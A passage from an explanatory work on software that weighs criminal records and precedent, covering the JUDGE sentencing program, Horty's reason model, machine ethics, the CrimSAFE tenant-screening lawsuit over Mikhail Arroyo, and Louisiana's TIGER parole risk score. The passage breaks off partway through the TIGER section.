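JUDGE takes a list of violent acts in the order they happened, with their results. In its first case, Ted slashes at Al with a knife, Al slashes back, and Ted stabs Al several times and kills him. The program first labels Ted's initial slash an unprovoked violation, Al's reply self-defence with equal force, and the stabbing an escalated retaliation. It then infers from these labels that Ted meant to kill.

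The word "retaliation" here implies that Al no longer posed a threat. Ted's lawyer would object that Al had a knife and had just used it. So JUDGE decides one of the hardest moral questions in the case before it uses any precedent.

The program then searches its memory for a similar crime, comparing the statute, who started the fight, the acts and results, and the labels. Its memory was empty when Ted's case arrived, so it used rules Bain had supplied to set the sentence at 40 to 50 years.

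In the second case, Randy hits Chuck with his fists and Chuck hits back. Randy slashes at Chuck with a knife, Chuck slashes back, and Randy stabs him to death. JUDGE retrieves Ted's case and compares the two, working backwards from the final acts. Both men meant to kill and did, and both were responding to a cut, so the program treats the final acts as equally bad and goes back a step. Ted's first slash was unprovoked, while Randy's followed an exchange of hard punches, so the program rates Ted's crime as somewhat worse.

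Randy still gets 40 to 50 years. The two cases share so many features that JUDGE forms a general rule from them, covering murders in which the offender started the fight, responded to a knife slash with a fatal stabbing, and meant to kill. The rule takes its sentence from the older case. Bain wanted sentences to reflect differences between crimes, but here the program gave the same sentence despite finding a difference.

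The third case only partly fits the rule. David starts a fight with Tim and knocks him to the ground, and Tim stabs him several times and kills him. JUDGE reduces the sentence slightly because the victim started the violence, then increases it moderately because Tim was responding to being knocked down, not to a knife. The resulting sentence is 45 to 50 years, with a higher minimum than that of Ted, who attacked a man with a knife without provocation. One could defend this by arguing that Tim escalated the violence more. Someone who cares more about who started the fight would swap "slightly" and "moderately", and Tim's sentence would go down instead of up.

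JUDGE stores each new case and each modified rule, so later sentences depend on earlier ones and ultimately on the first. If Bain's starting rules had given Ted 20 to 25 years, Randy would have received the same sentence. Riesbeck and Schank's *Micro JUDGE* presents a miniature version in which this dependence is easy to see. The program's memory starts empty, the user enters one fight and its sentence, and the program derives sentences for two more fights by adapting what it has stored.

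Von Hirsch, who defended the discount for first offenders, distinguishes two requirements for a fair scale of punishments. The scale must rank crimes correctly against each other (ordinal proportionality), and it must be neither too harsh nor too lenient overall (cardinal proportionality). JUDGE is aimed only at ordinal proportionality.

By the time he wrote, Bain had given the program 55 cases. Some were based on real manslaughters and assaults, but he made up most of them to get a variety of acts, results and degrees of justification. He does not compare JUDGE's sentences with those of real judges on the same facts, so we cannot tell how often a court would have agreed. The program also leaves out whether the offender pleaded guilty, how likely he is to offend again, and how serious his record is. It can rank two stabbings by severity, but it would give a man with five earlier stabbings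 the same sentence as a first offender who committed the same crime.

### Tools for real courts

Later developers designed systems for working judges. *Case-based Sentencing Using a Tree of Legal Concepts* (2001) describes the Judge's Apprentice, a system for robbery and rape cases in Israel. It uses a tree of 371 legal concepts relevant to sentencing. The user marks the concepts that apply, the system retrieves similar cases and picks the best one, and a formula computes a proposed sentence from that case.

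Another Israeli prototype evaluated the criminal record itself. Its developers drew up rules from statutes, case law and interviews with judges, lawyers, academics and probation officers. Because judges disagree about why a record matters, the developers let each user enter his own preferences as numerical coefficients. A judge concerned with desert and one concerned with preventing crime could therefore get different evaluations of the same record, and each could see which coefficients had caused the difference. The drawback is that two defendants with the same record may fare differently because their judges entered different numbers.

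That is a serious drawback, since people mostly wanted these systems to make sentences more uniform. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on whether AI can reduce differences between judges, notes that several of the early systems were not seen as successes.

### Precedent as an ordering of reasons

JUDGE can adjust an old sentence to fit a new crime, but it has no test for whether a new decision contradicts an old one. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has been developing such a test since 2011. He calls it the reason model of precedent.

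The model describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. A precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome, and the reason, meaning the winning side's factors that the decision-maker relied on. The decision implies a ranking in which that reason outweighs all the losing side's factors. A later decision is permitted if the ranking it implies is consistent with the rankings from earlier decisions.

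Suppose a licensing panel decides whether people with convictions may work as locksmiths, and it considers five factors. A violent offence and a recent offence (within the last three years) count against a licence. A first offence (only one conviction), a long clean period (ten years or more) and restitution to the victim count in favour. The panel has decided two cases, and two more applicants are waiting.

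| Applicant | Against | In favour | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Violent offence | First offence, long clean period | Granted | Long clean period |
| Ben | Recent offence | First offence, restitution | Refused | Recent offence |
| Carl | Violent offence | Long clean period | ? | |
| Dina | Violent offence | First offence, restitution | ? | |

The two decisions give these orderings, where > means "outweighs":

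- from Ana's case, {long clean period} > {violent offence};
- from Ben's case, {recent offence} > {first offence, restitution}.

Carl has two convictions, so his record is worse than Ana's. To refuse him, the panel would have to treat his violent offence as outweighing his long clean period, the reverse of what it did for Ana. It must therefore grant the licence. This result depends on the reason the panel gave in Ana's case. If the panel had relied on both her long clean period and the fact that the offence was her first, the ordering would have been {first offence, long clean period} > {violent offence}, and it could have refused Carl.

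The panel can decide Dina's case either way without contradicting earlier decisions. If it refuses her a licence because of the violence, it adds {violent offence} > {first offence, restitution}. If it grants the licence because she compensated her victim, it adds {restitution} > {violent offence}. Either decision binds the panel in later cases. For example, if it grants Dina a licence because she made restitution, it must also grant one to the next violent offender who did so, even if he has two convictions, as long as nothing else counts against him.

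A points system such as the federal sentencing table would have given Dina a total, as it does for everyone. The reason model instead shows that the panel has never decided this question, so a machine can tell that it should ask a person. The model also needs no numbers, only the judgement that a long clean period outweighs a violent offence. The weights don't have to add up either. A long clean period may outweigh a violent offence in one case and lying on the application form in another, but not outweigh both together.

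If an applicant called Emil has a violent offence and a long clean period but lied on the form, the panel may refuse him despite Ana's case, because Ana didn't lie. Lawyers call this *distinguishing* a precedent. On the usual account, Ana's case created the rule "grant a licence after a long clean period", and the panel adds "unless the applicant lied" when it refuses Emil. Many legal theorists think later courts may narrow an earlier rule in this way if the narrower rule still supports the results of the earlier cases. Horty proved that this account and his own permit exactly the same decisions.

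The model has two limits that matter for criminal records. First, each factor always favours the same side, so the model can't represent the charity that wants a mentor with a conviction unless someone sets up a separate list of factors for that decision. Second, its basic form assumes that the precedents don't already conflict. The Connecticut judge's two answers make that assumption hard to believe of real courts. Ilaria Canavotto, a philosopher who works with Horty, has generalised the model to handle precedents that contradict each other. In her version, roughly, a new decision must not add another conflict.

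### When severity comes in degrees

"Violent offence" covers both a shove and a stabbing, and a clean period of ten years counts the same as one of forty. Horty therefore developed a version in which a case has values on several dimensions. Suppose the panel now scores the offence's severity from 0 to 10 and counts the years since it happened. It once granted a licence to an applicant with an offence of severity 6, committed twelve years earlier.

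The simplest way to use this precedent is to ask whether a new applicant does at least as well on every dimension. An applicant with a severity of 4 and fifteen clean years does better on both, so the panel must grant the licence. An applicant with a severity of 8 and fifteen clean years does better on years but worse on severity. The panel may then decide either way, because the model has no rule for how many extra years offset a point of severity.

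Each new decision reduces this freedom. If the panel refuses the applicant with a severity of 8 and fifteen years, it must also refuse anyone with a more severe offence and fewer years. Likewise, each grant commits it to granting anyone with a less severe offence and more years. As decisions accumulate, fewer combinations of severity and years remain undecided, and the panel gradually establishes how many years offset a given severity without ever stating a rule.

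Reasons should narrow the region further, but Horty found that they do not, and that the model gives the same results as the simple comparison on every dimension. Suppose the panel granted the first licence because the clean period was "at least ten years". A new applicant has a severity of 5 and eleven clean years. He meets the threshold and his offence was less severe, but the panel could still refuse him. It could reply that a clean period of less than twelve years is itself a reason to refuse, and that this reason did not apply to the earlier applicant, who had exactly twelve. The panel can give a reply of this kind whenever a new applicant falls short of the earlier one on any dimension.

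Horty has proposed refinements so that the reason still counts. In *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, Prakken (2021) critically examined Horty's version and a rival one by Adam Rigoni, and proposed an alternative. Researchers therefore still disagree about how far a stated threshold should bind a later decision. This matters in practice because an applicant who has read that ten years is enough will reasonably expect a licence after eleven.

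### Learning from ethicists or from the people in charge

A precedent binds even if the panel was wrong. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who were among the founders of machine ethics, wanted a machine to learn from better examples. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a published discussion of their work, Susan Anderson criticises AI researchers for trying to reproduce human values, since people often behave badly. The Andersons instead start from particular cases on which ethicists agree and have a program work out a principle that fits them.

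They score each possible action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. Following the philosopher W. D. Ross, they treat every duty as *prima facie*, meaning that it counts but a stronger duty can override it. A learning program then compares the scores of the two actions in each case and looks for a condition on the differences that holds whenever ethicists preferred the first action and fails whenever they preferred the second.

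Their best-known example is a patient who refuses treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind, and has duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, and do good. From a small set of agreed cases, the program derived the principle that the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and if accepting it would lead either to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit. Under this principle, the worker should accept a refusal that comes from settled religious conviction, even if the patient may die, but challenge one that comes from panic if it would seriously damage his health.

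The principle is short enough for a doctor to read and dispute, which is an advantage over a fitted model with hundreds of weights. Anderson and colleagues make this argument against deep learning, the technique behind LLMs. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee the ethical behaviour of systems that learn in an opaque way from data nobody has vetted.

The method is hard to apply to criminal records because it needs agreement to begin with. The Andersons chose medicine partly because medical ethicists had discussed many real cases and were starting to reach a consensus, which was easier because everyone involved wants the patient to get better. Theorists of punishment have no such consensus. Fletcher, von Hirsch and Lee would give three different sentences for a third burglary. They might all agree that a dismissed charge should not lengthen a sentence, but a program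 that learned only from such easy cases would give a court little of the guidance it needs on a third burglary.

Michael Anderson suggests that if competing duties are nearly tied when time runs out, the machine can choose either action. That is sensible for a robot that must act within seconds. But a licensing panel usually has weeks, and an applicant rejected by the equivalent of a coin toss would have good reason to complain. When the reasons are that close, the machine should pass the case to a person.

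Canavotto and Horty have proposed a way to build a machine's norms from earlier decisions, without needing a consensus among experts. People with authority over the machine decide cases as they come up and give their reasons. The machine stores the decisions as precedents and follows them where they settle a new case. In one of their examples, which involves a robot childminder, two parents decide on different evenings whether a child may stay up. Each treats the other's decisions as binding, and the household gradually acquires rules that neither parent wrote down in advance.

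The advantage for the locksmith panel is that it does not have to rank every combination of factors before the first applicant arrives. Five factors allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Members with different values can also contribute to one set of norms, as long as each respects what the others have decided.

But the order in which cases arrive then matters a great deal. If the first violent offender to apply is charming, the panel may grant a licence for a reason that binds it for years. If the early members are prejudiced, later members must respect a ranking of reasons they would never have chosen. Courts deal with this by overruling bad precedents, and a machine would need a similar procedure and someone with the authority to use it. This method therefore depends on the legitimacy of whoever decides, rather than on agreement among experts, as the Andersons'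 method does.

### Who decides what the factors are?

All these systems start from a description that somebody else has written. JUDGE received its fights as lists of coded acts. The user of the Judge's Apprentice had to choose among 371 concepts. CATO, an influential program for arguing about trade secrets, had 26 factors. In the locksmith example, the five factors and the fact that Ana's offence was violent were given before the reasoning began.

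The main objection to the whole approach is that most of the moral judgement goes into describing the case. Once we know that Carl's offence was violent, that his clean period was long and that nothing else matters, the remaining logic is easy. The choice of factors also determines whether precedent binds anyone. Emil's lie was a good reason to distinguish his case from Ana's, but a panel that wanted to refuse Carl could distinguish his case by saying that he is left-handed and Ana was not. The ordering of reasons does not prevent this. It takes a prior judgement that handedness is irrelevant, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could make all such judgements in advance.

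Even with a fixed list, someone has to decide whether each factor is present. Suppose a burglar pushed past the owner as he ran away. His licence may depend on whether that counts as a violent offence. Canavotto and Horty have extended the reason model to questions like this, so the panel could treat "violent offence" as a conclusion with its own factors, such as physical contact, a weapon or an injury, and build up precedents about what counts as violence. This makes the classification more consistent and records the reasons for it, but somebody must still decide whether the push was physical contact or an accident in a narrow hallway.

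Missing information is another difficulty. Prakken examines the difference between a factor that a description omits and one that it denies. If Dina's file doesn't mention restitution, she may never have paid, or no clerk may have recorded it. A program that treats the two alike will penalise people for incomplete paperwork. Gaps in a criminal record can also work in a person's favour, since "no recorded offence for ten years" may only mean that the person lived abroad.

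Researchers in AI and law once needed trained people to read each judgement and mark the factors by hand. An LLM can now read a case file and propose which of the panel's five factors apply, with the passage that supports each one. A formal model can then work out whether the precedents settle the case. Splitting the work this way is better than asking the LLM for a verdict, because if the LLM marks the burglar's push as violence, the applicant can see that entry, dispute it, and find out whether changing it would change the result.

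Researchers can check the LLM's markings against those of human experts. A high score would show that the LLM applies the experts' categories as they do, but not that "violent offence" is the right category or that the experts were right about the push. The markings may also change with the wording of the file, which could lead the formal model to opposite results even though its reasoning is valid each time. The panel could test for this by rewording the same file several times.

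An LLM can also propose the list of factors itself, after reading thousands of past decisions. Like a regression on past sentences, it may then carry over a doubtful consideration such as unemployment. It will probably miss anything that influenced earlier decision-makers but that they never wrote down. LLMs therefore make it much easier to draft and apply a list of factors, but someone with authority must still decide whether unemployment belongs on it.

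## A tenant-screening filter: CrimSAFE and the Arroyo case

CrimSAFE is a program that checks the criminal records of people applying to rent flats in the United States. Its maker, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, drew up the list of factors, and each landlord decides how long each one counts. In April 2016 the property company WinnResidential used it to screen Mikhail Arroyo, a severely disabled man whose mother wanted to care for him at home, and turned him away because of an unproven shoplifting charge. The lawsuit over this refusal ran from 2018 to 2026, and its evidence shows in unusual detail how a criminal-record filter works.

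### A grid of look-back periods

CoreLogic sold two products that searched the same database. CrimCHECK gave the landlord every record that matched the applicant. CrimSAFE cost more because it left out the records that the landlord considered irrelevant. According to the trial judgment, the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the landlord tells the program what is irrelevant by filling in a grid. It has 36 rows for types of offence, such as homicide, assault and non-violent family offences. Its four columns combine severity with disposition:

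- felony conviction;
- other felony charge;
- other conviction;
- other criminal charge.

A felony is a more serious crime, usually one that can bring more than a year in prison. In each of the 144 cells the landlord enters a look-back period, from 0 to 99 years for convictions and from 0 to 7 years for charges. The program then applies one rule to every record it finds:

flag the applicant if age of the record ≤ look-back period for its row and column

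A landlord who enters 99 years is banning people for life. The woman who committed a burglary at twenty-two is now thirty-four. Her search will show no disqualifying record if the landlord entered ten years for that kind of conviction, but it will show one if he entered fifteen, regardless of her twelve law-abiding years.

CrimSAFE doesn't estimate anything, unlike scores that predict reoffending. It is an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The grid looks the same whether a landlord who enters five years for theft convictions is worried about further thefts or thinks that thieves don't deserve a nice flat.

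Before the program can apply the landlord's numbers, someone has to assign each record to a row. A 2020 ruling in the case, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2024) filed on appeal, describes how CoreLogic did this. The database held more than 579 million records from over 800 sources, with more than ten million different descriptions of offences. Employees and contractors had sorted the descriptions by hand, and the program reused their classifications whenever a description came up again.

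CrimCHECK reported a criminal record for 14 per cent of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported one for only 6 per cent of the same group, so the filter hid the records of more than half of the applicants who had one. Under WinnResidential's own settings, CrimSAFE flagged 762 searches in 2018, or 2.2 per cent of the company's applicants. These figures show how many records the filter hid, but finding out whether it hid the right ones would require looking at both the records it hid and the ones it reported.

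### What happened to Mikhail Arroyo

In July 2014, when Arroyo was twenty, Pennsylvania authorities charged him with retail theft. It was a summary offence, which ranks below a misdemeanour, because it was his first such offence and the goods were worth less than $150. A year later an accident left him with a brain injury. He could not walk or talk and needed help with every daily activity.

By April 2016 he was well enough to leave his nursing home. His mother, Carmen Arroyo, was his conservator, meaning a court had put her in charge of his affairs. She lived in ArtSpace Windham, a Connecticut apartment complex that WinnResidential managed, and she applied to move with him into a two-bedroom flat there.

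WinnResidential had set CrimSAFE to flag every theft charge from the previous three years. Arroyo's was 21 months old, so the program flagged him. The grid could represent only some of the facts that a thoughtful landlord would have wanted to know:

| Fact about Arroyo | Place in the grid |
|---|---|
| The offence was theft | A row |
| It was not a felony | A column |
| It was 21 months old | Compared with the look-back period |
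| No court had convicted him | A column, shared by pending and dropped charges |
| It was a first offence involving goods worth under $150 | None |
| He was twenty at the time | None, though staff had typed in his date of birth |
| He could no longer walk or talk | None |
| He would live with his mother, an existing tenant | None |

The on-site property manager saw even less than the grid contained. Her report showed "Record(s) Found" and mentioned a criminal court action in Pennsylvania, without naming the offence. Its instructions were to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then to follow the company's screening policies. She could not verify anything, because WinnResidential had switched off its on-site staff's access to the records. Its executives could open the full report, which gave the offence and the disposition. Arroyo's mother had told the property manager that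 he was disabled, but the manager didn't know what he was supposed to have done.

She told Ms Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note. WinnResidential had also prepared a letter, which Ms Arroyo never received, saying that CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it. WinnResidential later told a state commission that it did not know the details behind each refusal and trusted the screening company's results. Anyone who wanted to know why Ms Arroyo could not have the flat would have gone back and forth between the two companies.

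When Ms Arroyo asked for her son's file, CoreLogic told her for months that it could release it only if she had a power of attorney, which her son no longer had the mental capacity to sign. It then agreed to accept her conservatorship certificate, but only with a visible court seal, which her copies never showed. She learned about the shoplifting charge in December 2016 and sent her son's medical history to the court in Pennsylvania. By April 2017 the charge was gone. WinnResidential accepted him that June, ten days after a hearing before the state commission. WinnResidential and ArtSpace also agreed to pay $50,000.

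Arroyo had spent almost fourteen extra months in the nursing home. Under the three-year setting, the charge would have become too old to count in July 2017, less than four weeks after WinnResidential let him in.

### Three faults with different remedies

**Coarse categories.** CrimSAFE groups a charge for stealing a $20 shirt with a much more serious theft charge that falls just short of a felony, so a landlord who wants to flag one has to flag the other. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023 in support of the Arroyos' appeal, cites a worse example from the 2020 ruling. CrimSAFE put certain traffic accidents in the same category as vandalism and property damage, although CoreLogic conceded that those accidents had nothing to do with whether someone would be a good tenant.

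More rows and columns would help, but landlords already had trouble choosing 144 numbers, and four grades of severity instead of two would double the grid to 288 cells. When some landlords asked CoreLogic's managers for advice, the managers told them what other customers had chosen. A landlord who copies those settings may never have thought about the weights he is using.

**Charges treated like convictions.** A flagged charge and a flagged conviction produced the same message, so the property manager could not tell whether Arroyo had stolen anything. WinnResidential could have prevented this by entering 0 in the two columns for charges. There is some reason to count a pending charge, since a tenant who goes to prison may stop paying rent. CoreLogic's expert witness made a similar point, but also said that arrests that had not led to convictions would not be relevant to accepting a tenant.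 One of the Arroyos' experts acknowledged that people with an earlier arrest are statistically more likely to be arrested again, but she described this as further contact with the criminal justice system, which becomes more likely once a person's name is in it. The higher rate of re-arrest may therefore reflect police behavior as much as the person's own.

Even a landlord who thinks pending charges matter should treat them differently from charges prosecutors have dropped. A pending charge is unresolved, so the landlord can ask the applicant about it or wait for the outcome. CrimSAFE's grid puts both in the same column. If the database had kept Arroyo's charge after Pennsylvania withdrew it, the program would have continued to flag him.

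**The filter could not consider Arroyo's present condition.** Even if the grid had had a hundred columns and Arroyo had admitted the theft, it would have been absurd to keep him out of the building to protect the neighbours' belongings. He could not walk to a neighbour's door, so the chance of another theft was close to zero. But the accident was not part of his criminal record, and no look-back period could have taken it into account.

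Philosophers have cases like this in mind when they say that one fact can cancel the force of another. A designer could add a box for severe disability, but the next applicant might have had a religious conversion, or stolen food at sixteen to feed a younger brother. Someone has to look at the record and the person together. CrimSAFE allowed for this, because a landlord could accept an applicant it had flagged. But at WinnResidential, the employee who had spoken to the mother could not see the record.

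An executive explained that WinnResidential hid the records because on-site staff might let their own interests, such as leasing commissions, affect the decision. That was a sensible reason, but if junior staff can't be trusted to decide, someone senior has to review every flagged application before the company refuses it. At the 2018 rate, that would have meant about fifteen files a week for a company that managed more than 120,000 homes.

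### Is it enough to be consistent?

CoreLogic advertised CrimSAFE as a way to screen applicants consistently, with some justification. A leasing agent who sees every record may be shocked by a thirty-year-old conviction, or may be more forgiving of applicants she likes. With CrimSAFE, she never sees the old conviction, and two applicants with the same record get the same result. People with old or minor records were probably better off with the filter than with CrimCHECK and a nervous leasing agent.

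How much old and minor offences matter still depends on the settings. The program will flag a forty-year-old conviction for one landlord but not for another. Even a landlord who forgot to fill in part of the grid was in effect making a choice, since CoreLogic warned in a training slide that unconfigured categories would lead to "high declines". Under WinnResidential's settings, the program flagged Arroyo for a very minor offence.

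Consistency is also useful only if the categories group similar cases together. CrimSAFE would have returned the same message for a healthy 21-year-old shoplifter and a man who can't leave his bed without help if their charges had the same date, even though the cases are not alike in any way that should matter to a landlord.

Consistent screening can still have a disparate impact. Figures in the *Joint Appendix* indicate that African Americans were more than four times as likely as white Americans to have ever been in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. It was hard to measure from CoreLogic's own data how far CrimSAFE reproduced this gap. The company had the race or ethnicity of nearly 80 per cent of the applicants who matched a criminal record, but not of those who didn't, so it could not compare pass rates across groups.

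CoreLogic's other defence is that the landlord makes the decision. In training, it told the landlord's staff to consult their company's own policies, and its contract made the landlord responsible for obeying the law. But in a 2015 sales proposal, it promised that "an accept/decline leasing decision is delivered to your staff", and Arroyo's report had a section titled "Lease Decision". At a review meeting in 2019, CoreLogic gave WinnResidential a list of settings the landlord might increase if it was having trouble with a "criminal element" at its properties. Staff who get these messages and can't see the record are unlikely to investigate further when an applicant is flagged.

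### Individualised assessment

The usual American test for an individualised assessment comes from an employment case, *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*. The railway refused to hire anyone with a conviction for more than a minor traffic offence. It turned away Buck Green, a Black applicant for a clerk's job who had been to prison for refusing military service. In 1975 a federal appeals court held that the ban violated the law against racial discrimination in employment, because it excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and the railway could not show that it needed so broad a rule. Two years later the court approved an order that let the railway consider a conviction if it took into account the nature and gravity of the offence, the time that had passed, and the nature of the job.

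In housing, a criminal record is judged against the landlord's purpose, such as protecting residents and property, instead of the requirements of a job. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal agency responsible for fair housing, issued guidance on criminal records on 4 April 2016. HUD warned that landlords would probably be unable to justify a policy that ignored the nature, severity and recency of a crime, and that they could not justify excluding people for arrests without convictions. It recommended individualised assessments over blanket bans.

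CrimSAFE's grid looks like an attempt to turn this test into software. The rows represent the nature of the offence, the columns its gravity, and the number in each cell the time that has passed. A landlord could choose each number with its purpose in mind. But applying all three factors to a category of offence does not assess an individual. The grid can show which files deserve attention, but a person still has to read them.

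The guidance came out 22 days before WinnResidential refused Arroyo. CoreLogic emailed its customers about it on 15 April and advised them to review their policies with their lawyers. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the legal department. The company changed its settings in May and again in July, too late for Arroyo's April application. It does not seem to have rerun his application under the new settings.

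The federal position is less certain, at least in employment, since the EEOC withdrew its old guidance on disparate impact in June 2026, though an agency can't rescind a statute or a court ruling such as *Green*. In housing, courts were still applying HUD's formal regulation on disparate impact in February 2026. Under that regulation, the plaintiff must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. If the courts accept the Justice Department's constitutional objection in employment, this regulation may be at risk too.

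### Who refused Arroyo the flat?

Ms Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a non-profit that had helped her, sued CoreLogic in 2018. They mainly claimed that CrimSAFE had a disparate impact on Latino and African American applicants. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to rent someone a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or national origin. CoreLogic had not refused to rent Ms Arroyo anything, so the case depended on whether it had made the flat unavailable.

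The two companies had each made some of the choices that led to the refusal:

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which offences share a category | CoreLogic |
| Felony or not, charge or conviction, as the only columns | CoreLogic |
| A maximum of seven years for charges | CoreLogic |
| Three years for theft charges | WinnResidential |
| No access to records for on-site staff | WinnResidential (CoreLogic's default was full access) |
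| Refusing the application | WinnResidential |

In 2020 the US District Court for the District of Connecticut ruled that a reasonable person could find CoreLogic a cause of the refusal, because CrimSAFE let landlords exclude people who had never been convicted and reduced their discretion by lumping offences together. After a ten-day trial in 2022, the court found CoreLogic's connection with the refusal too "tenuous" for it to be liable for discrimination, because the landlord had decided who saw the records, which records were relevant, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. The court did find that CoreLogic had broken the law on consumer reports by demanding a power of attorney that Arroyo could not give, and awarded him $1,000 plus punitive damages.

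The US Department of Justice argued on appeal that the court had given too much importance to who made the final decision. Courts had already held that insurance companies can make housing unavailable, although they don't sell houses, because a buyer who can't get insurance can't get the loan he needs to buy. The department thought that a favourable screening report had become a similar requirement for many tenants. It also pointed out that nobody would pay for CrimSAFE if it didn't influence landlords' decisions.

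The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided the appeal, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, on 20 February 2026. The judges agreed with the department that the Fair Housing Act does not exempt any type of company, and said that the trial court had been wrong to treat whether the Act covered CoreLogic as a preliminary question. But they upheld the result because a plaintiff must show that the defendant directly caused the harm, not just that the harm was foreseeable. After CoreLogic supplied the program, WinnResidential made several free choices, including the setting for theft charges and the refusal itself.

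Ms Arroyo had argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the refusal by leaving old records and unproven charges out of the program. The judges replied that federal law allows screening companies to report charges for up to seven years, and that making lawful information available does not violate the Fair Housing Act. She also compared CoreLogic to a prejudiced supervisor whose false complaints lead an unsuspecting manager to fire someone. The employer can be liable in such cases even if the manager was not prejudiced. The judges rejected the comparison because CoreLogic's information was accurate and the policies were WinnResidential's own.

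They reversed the award over the consumer report too, since Ms Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic told her what it needed. They also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no right to sue, because spending money to oppose CoreLogic's practices did not count as an injury. Law360's *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. Corelogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, an index of press coverage of the case, describes the opinion as precedent-setting.

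The reasoning is persuasive about the setting that flagged Arroyo, since WinnResidential chose three years for theft charges and could have chosen zero. The reasoning is less persuasive about the categories, because a landlord who wanted to flag vandals but not careless drivers had no way to do so. The ruling also gives software companies a reason to offer customers as many options and as little advice as possible. CoreLogic's case was stronger because it had declined to recommend look-back periods, although it knew more about them than most of its customers did. A company that told landlords to ignore petty charges would do more good, but it would also come closer to making the decision itself.

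Neither court decided whether CrimSAFE weighed criminal records well. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that WinnResidential's policies might have an unlawful disparate impact, and found that CoreLogic would not be liable even then. WinnResidential had settled in 2017 and was not a defendant, so no judge had to decide whether three years was a reasonable time to hold an unproven theft charge against a rental applicant.

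## A risk score that decides parole eligibility in Louisiana

Louisiana's prisons use a program called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Unlike CrimSAFE, which makes no prediction, TIGER estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Since August 2024, prisoners have needed a "low" rating to get parole, which is supervised release before the end of a sentence, subject to rules such as a curfew. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, investigated TIGER in 2025 with Verite News, a New Orleans outlet. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners from parole.

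### A tool for choosing classes

The sociologist Ed Shihadeh and the lawyer Keith Nordyke developed TIGER at Louisiana State University (LSU) with the Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections, using a $1.75 million federal grant. They wanted to find the prisoners most likely to return to prison and give them the most help, such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training. The department's re-entry page still describes risk assessment as a basis for assigning people to programmes that will lower their risk.

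The state's previous tool asked 13 questions and rated most prisoners a medium risk, which gave the parole board little useful information. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts that tool's accuracy at 62 per cent and TIGER's at 80 per cent or more, based on fifteen years of data about more than 100,000 released prisoners. At the time, about 42 per cent of people leaving prison in Louisiana returned within five years, so a prediction that nobody would return would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. If LSU's figures measure the share of correct predictions, the old tool was only slightly better than that, while TIGER was much better but could still be wrong about one prisoner in five.

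At first, TIGER helped people get out of prison. Andrew Hundley had received a life sentence without parole at fifteen for second-degree murder. After the US Supreme Court gave such prisoners a chance of parole, the researchers calculated a low risk score for his 2016 hearing, and the board released him. When the board began using scores routinely in 2018, it treated them as one factor among several. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board until 2024, told ProPublica that he wouldn't have thrown out a case over a moderate rating and that he cared more about what the prisoner had accomplished.

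### How the score became a bar to parole

In 2024 the state made a low rating compulsory. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists five conditions, and a prisoner must meet all of them before the board can grant parole:

- no major disciplinary offence in the previous 36 months;
- 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them;
- treatment for substance abuse, if the prisoner needs it;
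- a literacy, adult education or job skills course, or a high-school equivalency certificate;
- a low-risk rating from a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department has approved.

Another law, the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. The score therefore mainly affects people who committed their crimes before that date.

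The first four conditions take account of what a prisoner has done in custody, but because he has to meet every condition, no number of courses can make up for a moderate rating. A points system would have let good conduct offset a bad history.

The low-risk condition may be older than the 2024 act. Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 5* (2024), the bill as filed, changes only the letter that labels the condition, which suggests that it was already in an earlier list. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) reports that some prisoners could previously get parole by a majority vote if they met certain benchmarks, but the vote must now be unanimous. A low rating may have made parole easier to get before it became a requirement.

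The law also doesn't define "low". TIGER sorts prisoners into low, moderate and high risk, and when ProPublica investigated, about 13,000 people, nearly half the prison population, were in the upper two bands. Some of them could not have applied for parole anyway. When a moderate rating only sent someone to a counselling course, a mistake wasted some teaching hours, but it can now keep a prisoner locked up for years longer. A careful designer would not assume that one cut-off suits both purposes.

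### Two men with the same rating

In July 2024, Louisiana prison officials wrote to tell Calvin Alexander that he was no longer eligible for parole because his TIGER risk score was moderate. His parole hearing had been set for September. Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and he had served more than half of a twenty-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. His daughter had made up a room for him in New Orleans.

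Earlier parole violations weigh heavily in the score. Alexander had been on parole after a drug possession conviction in 1994 and broken the conditions by drinking and staying out after curfew. Thirty years later, the violations still counted against him, and officials told him he could do nothing to change his score.

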